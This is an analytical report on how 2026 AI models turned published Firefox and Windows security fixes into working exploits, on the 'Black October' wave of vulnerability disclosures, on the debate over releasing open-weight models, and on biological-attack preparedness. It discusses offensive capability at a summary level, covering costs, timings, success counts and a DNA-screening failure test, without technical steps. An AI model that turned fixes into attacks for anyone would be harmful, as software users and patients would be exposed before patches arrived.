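The patch gap is the time when attackers can see a fix but users don't yet have it. It used to take experts weeks to work backwards from a fix to an attack, and few people had the skill. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017 spread 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited. In 2020 the security company Mandiant studied 25 such flaws and found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of them.

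Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, tested how much faster AI models can turn a published security fix into a working attack. They gave each model the published code changes for 18 Firefox security fixes, but not the confidential reports explaining the flaws. The median time between the publication of a fix and the release of a Firefox version containing it was 19 days. Mythos Preview worked out how to trigger 14 of the flaws and built working attacks from eight of them in about 12 hours. The first attack took just under an hour. Mozilla had released the Firefox version containing that fix 18 days after publishing the fix.

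The researchers, who work for Anthropic, tested only the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. An attacker would also have to get past the browser's other protections. But Firefox is close to the best case for defenders, since it downloads updates automatically. Hospital devices and factory control systems often wait much longer for a fix.

Keeping the source code secret did not prevent these attacks. Microsoft does not publish the code of Windows, so Xiao and colleagues gave the models only the finished program from before and after each of 21 fixes. Mythos Preview built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine, at an average cost of about $2,000 each. It finished all eight before Microsoft's automatic update service for organisations would normally have updated most of their computers.

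In June, few people outside Anthropic and its partners could use a model good enough to turn Firefox's security fixes into attacks, but by October anyone could download one. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 the information that was public when each of six Firefox versions came out between 17 September and 26 October. For every version, the model built a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

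The researchers had first spent more than $100,000 on preparation and experiments, so a beginner could not have repeated the work for $1,000. On the newest versions, the model also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Ament and colleagues reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on 27 October. They spent about as much trying to attack Google Chrome and failed, although they think a stronger open model might succeed.

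These results are a problem for Glasswing, because every public fix gives attackers another clue. A project that repairs hundreds of flaws without getting the new version to users quickly may leave some of them worse off for a time. Ament and colleagues recommend that maintainers keep security fixes private until they are ready to release them, and that they release them faster. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, which will protect users from many attackers, whatever model the attackers have, but a week is still much longer than 12 hours.

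### Whether Mythos was overhyped

In March 2026, leading models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. InfoQ (2026) noted that this gave defenders a temporary advantage, because a defender can repair a flaw without knowing how to exploit it. Mythos Preview largely removed the advantage a month later.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was only two or three months ahead. Some people had thought the two models were equal because they had seen results from an early version of Mythos Preview or from tests too easy to separate them.

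Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had probably also sharply increased spending on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws for the same money. In curl, a program that people had already checked with several AI tools, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Elsewhere, its main advantage may have been raising fewer false alarms than earlier models, which saves a lot of time for the people who check each report.

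If Epoch AI is right, defenders could have done much of the searching for flaws with models already on sale, while attackers had no equal substitute for Mythos Preview's skill at exploiting them. Withholding Mythos Preview would then have hindered attackers a good deal and most defenders fairly little. Defenders did lose something, though, because a working attack shows which flaws need repair first.

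### Black October

In the second half of October 2026, researchers disclosed so many serious flaws in widely used software that people began to call the month "Black October". The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) described a debate over whether AI was to blame.

The best-known case was PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. The flaws could let an attacker run programs on a website's server, and The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that both scored 9.2 out of 10 for severity. Two security companies, Calif and Wiz, found them separately, according to *Is this the new cyber normal?* (Silcock, 2026), a software developer's account of the month. Calif was working for an OpenAI programme that repairs open-source software, Wiz belongs to Google, and both used closed models.

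An audit had already found one of the two flaws in 2024. PHP's maintainers left it unfixed because they had more urgent problems, could not agree on a fix, and knew of no way to exploit it. That was reasonable when exploiting a flaw took rare skill, but AI models have made leaving flaws unfixed much riskier. Other projects presumably have similar lists of flaws that once seemed harmless.

The maintainers planned to release the fix on 22 October, but brought it forward by a day after someone who seems not to have known about the secrecy agreement posted details on a public forum. The PHP Foundation also blamed Calif for leaking a video of the attack, and another company, Chainguard, for publishing fixes six hours too soon. According to Silcock, attackers were exploiting the flaws before the official fix came out. *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu,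 2026) reported on 23 October that exploitation was under way. Many organisations switched off their servers while they waited.

Even defenders who react quickly can be wrong about whether they are safe. The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE Across 12 Years* (2026) reported that GitLab, which programmers use to store and share code, had repaired a 12-year-old flaw with the maximum severity score of 10. Alpine Linux, an open-source project, updated its copy of GitLab but later learned that this had not repaired the underlying flaw in Ruby, the language GitLab uses. The project rebuilt its server after someone tried to break in, according to The Hacker News' *Attacker Tried to Exploit Alpine Linux’s GitLab via CVSS 10.0 Flaw* (2026).

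The disclosures continued in mid-November, when Calif announced a flaw in the programming language Java that could let outsiders take over servers running Jira, Jenkins and several other common programs, according to The Hacker News' *Java4Shell Flaw* (2026).

Open models probably had little to do with most of these discoveries. Researchers used closed models to find PHP2Shell, and Epoch AI's figures show disclosures rising sharply in April and May, before any open model came close to Mythos Preview. Open models may have helped the attackers who followed, since GLM-5.3 can turn a published fix into an attack, but nobody has shown publicly how often they did. Some of the month's crime also relied on familiar methods. The ransomware gang in Cimpanu's report reached its victims through their IT provider, as criminals did long before AI could help them.

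### Would an open Mythos have been fine?

Shortly before the worst of the disclosures, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. GLM-5.3, which he considered about as capable, had been publicly downloadable for more than a month, and he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He expected an open Mythos to cause more security incidents, which he thought would be bad, but no sudden jump in risk.

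Lambert (2026) returned to the question on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, where he collected predictions that others had made in April, including one by Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The table compares these predictions, and Lambert's own, with events up to the end of October.

| Who and when | Prediction | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 7 April | Such capabilities would soon spread, and the effects "could be severe" | They had partly spread within five months, with effects still in dispute |
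| Mowshowitz, 9 April | "Chaos" if attackers had Mythos, with unknown flaws to exploit in nearly all software | Serious flaws in much-used software, with disruption mainly for companies that run large online services |
| Wiblin, 10 April | "An actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got it | No known disaster from GLM-5.3, the nearest open model |
| Lambert, before the October wave | More incidents but no sudden change in risk | Far more disclosures and some attacks, but no collapse |

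Lambert largely stood by his argument but said he was nervous about it. He no longer thought "fine" was the right word for a change that would force the software industry into expensive and difficult work, and he gave more credit to people who had warned of a period of instability. He still expected companies to muddle through. Some of his opponents had also become less certain. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin described himself as "50/50" on the question.

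GLM-5.3 does not fully match the model in Lambert's thought experiment, because it was weaker at exploiting flaws. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a fairer comparison, but Moonshot published it only in November, so there has been little time to see its effects.

The release date also matters. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, attackers would have had it before most Glasswing partners could repair their software. By the time Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, those partners had been working on repairs for more than four months. A fairly calm September may therefore mean the delay worked, rather than that it was unnecessary. But the delay can't be the whole explanation, because most of the flaws Anthropic had reported to open-source projects were still unrepaired in November and no collapse had followed.

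One reason may be that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. Lambert points out that a hacker who has found a way to break into Firefox still has to set up a harmful web page for victims to visit. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe makes much the same observation but finds it less comforting. Criminals work through many small tasks, so an open model that is moderately good at all of them, and that no company can monitor, may help them more than one that is brilliant at writing exploits. If so, the harm from open models would appear as a gradual rise in ordinary crime, which people watching for a disaster might miss.

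### Preparing for biological attacks

A software company can send a fix for a flaw to all its customers overnight, but protecting people from a new virus takes much longer. During Covid-19, scientists had the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020 and designed the first vaccines within days, but Britain did not authorise one for general use until December. By then about 1.5 million people had died. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, wants to cut the time to 100 days. Those 100 days would start only after someone had identified the virus, and factories and clinics would need more time afterwards to vaccinate everyone.

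Defenders against biological attacks also can't use a head start as Glasswing's partners did. The partners searched the programs that attackers would later search, and each repair removed a flaw for good. Biologists can't list in advance every virus an attacker might make. If they used a capable model to look for dangerous ones, they might write the instructions they were trying to keep from others. The same problem divided flu researchers in 2011.

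Preparation in biology therefore mostly means defences that work against many diseases at once:

- Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen every order and customer, so that fewer attackers get the materials.
- Hospitals and governments can stockpile reusable respirators, which protect essential workers against almost any airborne germ.
- Building owners can clean indoor air with better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light.
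- Health agencies can test sewage and patients' samples for unfamiliar germs, to notice an outbreak sooner.
- Governments can pay for spare vaccine factories and arrange clinical trials in advance.

Within a few months, governments could buy respirators and require all DNA suppliers to screen their orders. Better screening is needed, because in a test that Kevin Esvelt and two colleagues described in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 flu virus. New air systems and vaccine factories would take years, so a lead of five to seven months would shorten the dangerous period only slightly unless the work had already begun.

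Supporters of restriction can reasonably conclude that dangerous biological capabilities should be delayed much longer than hacking capabilities. Defenders need more time, and a single failure could kill far more people. A longer delay may also be easier to achieve, because developers can leave much of the dangerous knowledge out of an open model's training data. An attacker who gets a capable model must still find materials and do the laboratory work, which gives defenders some extra time they don't have against hackers.

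The trials with novices have not settled how much AI adds to the biological danger. This doubt weakens the case for restriction more than the case for preparation. If the danger turns out to be small, withholding a model will have denied researchers a useful tool for little benefit, but respirators, clean air and early detection will still protect people from natural pandemics.
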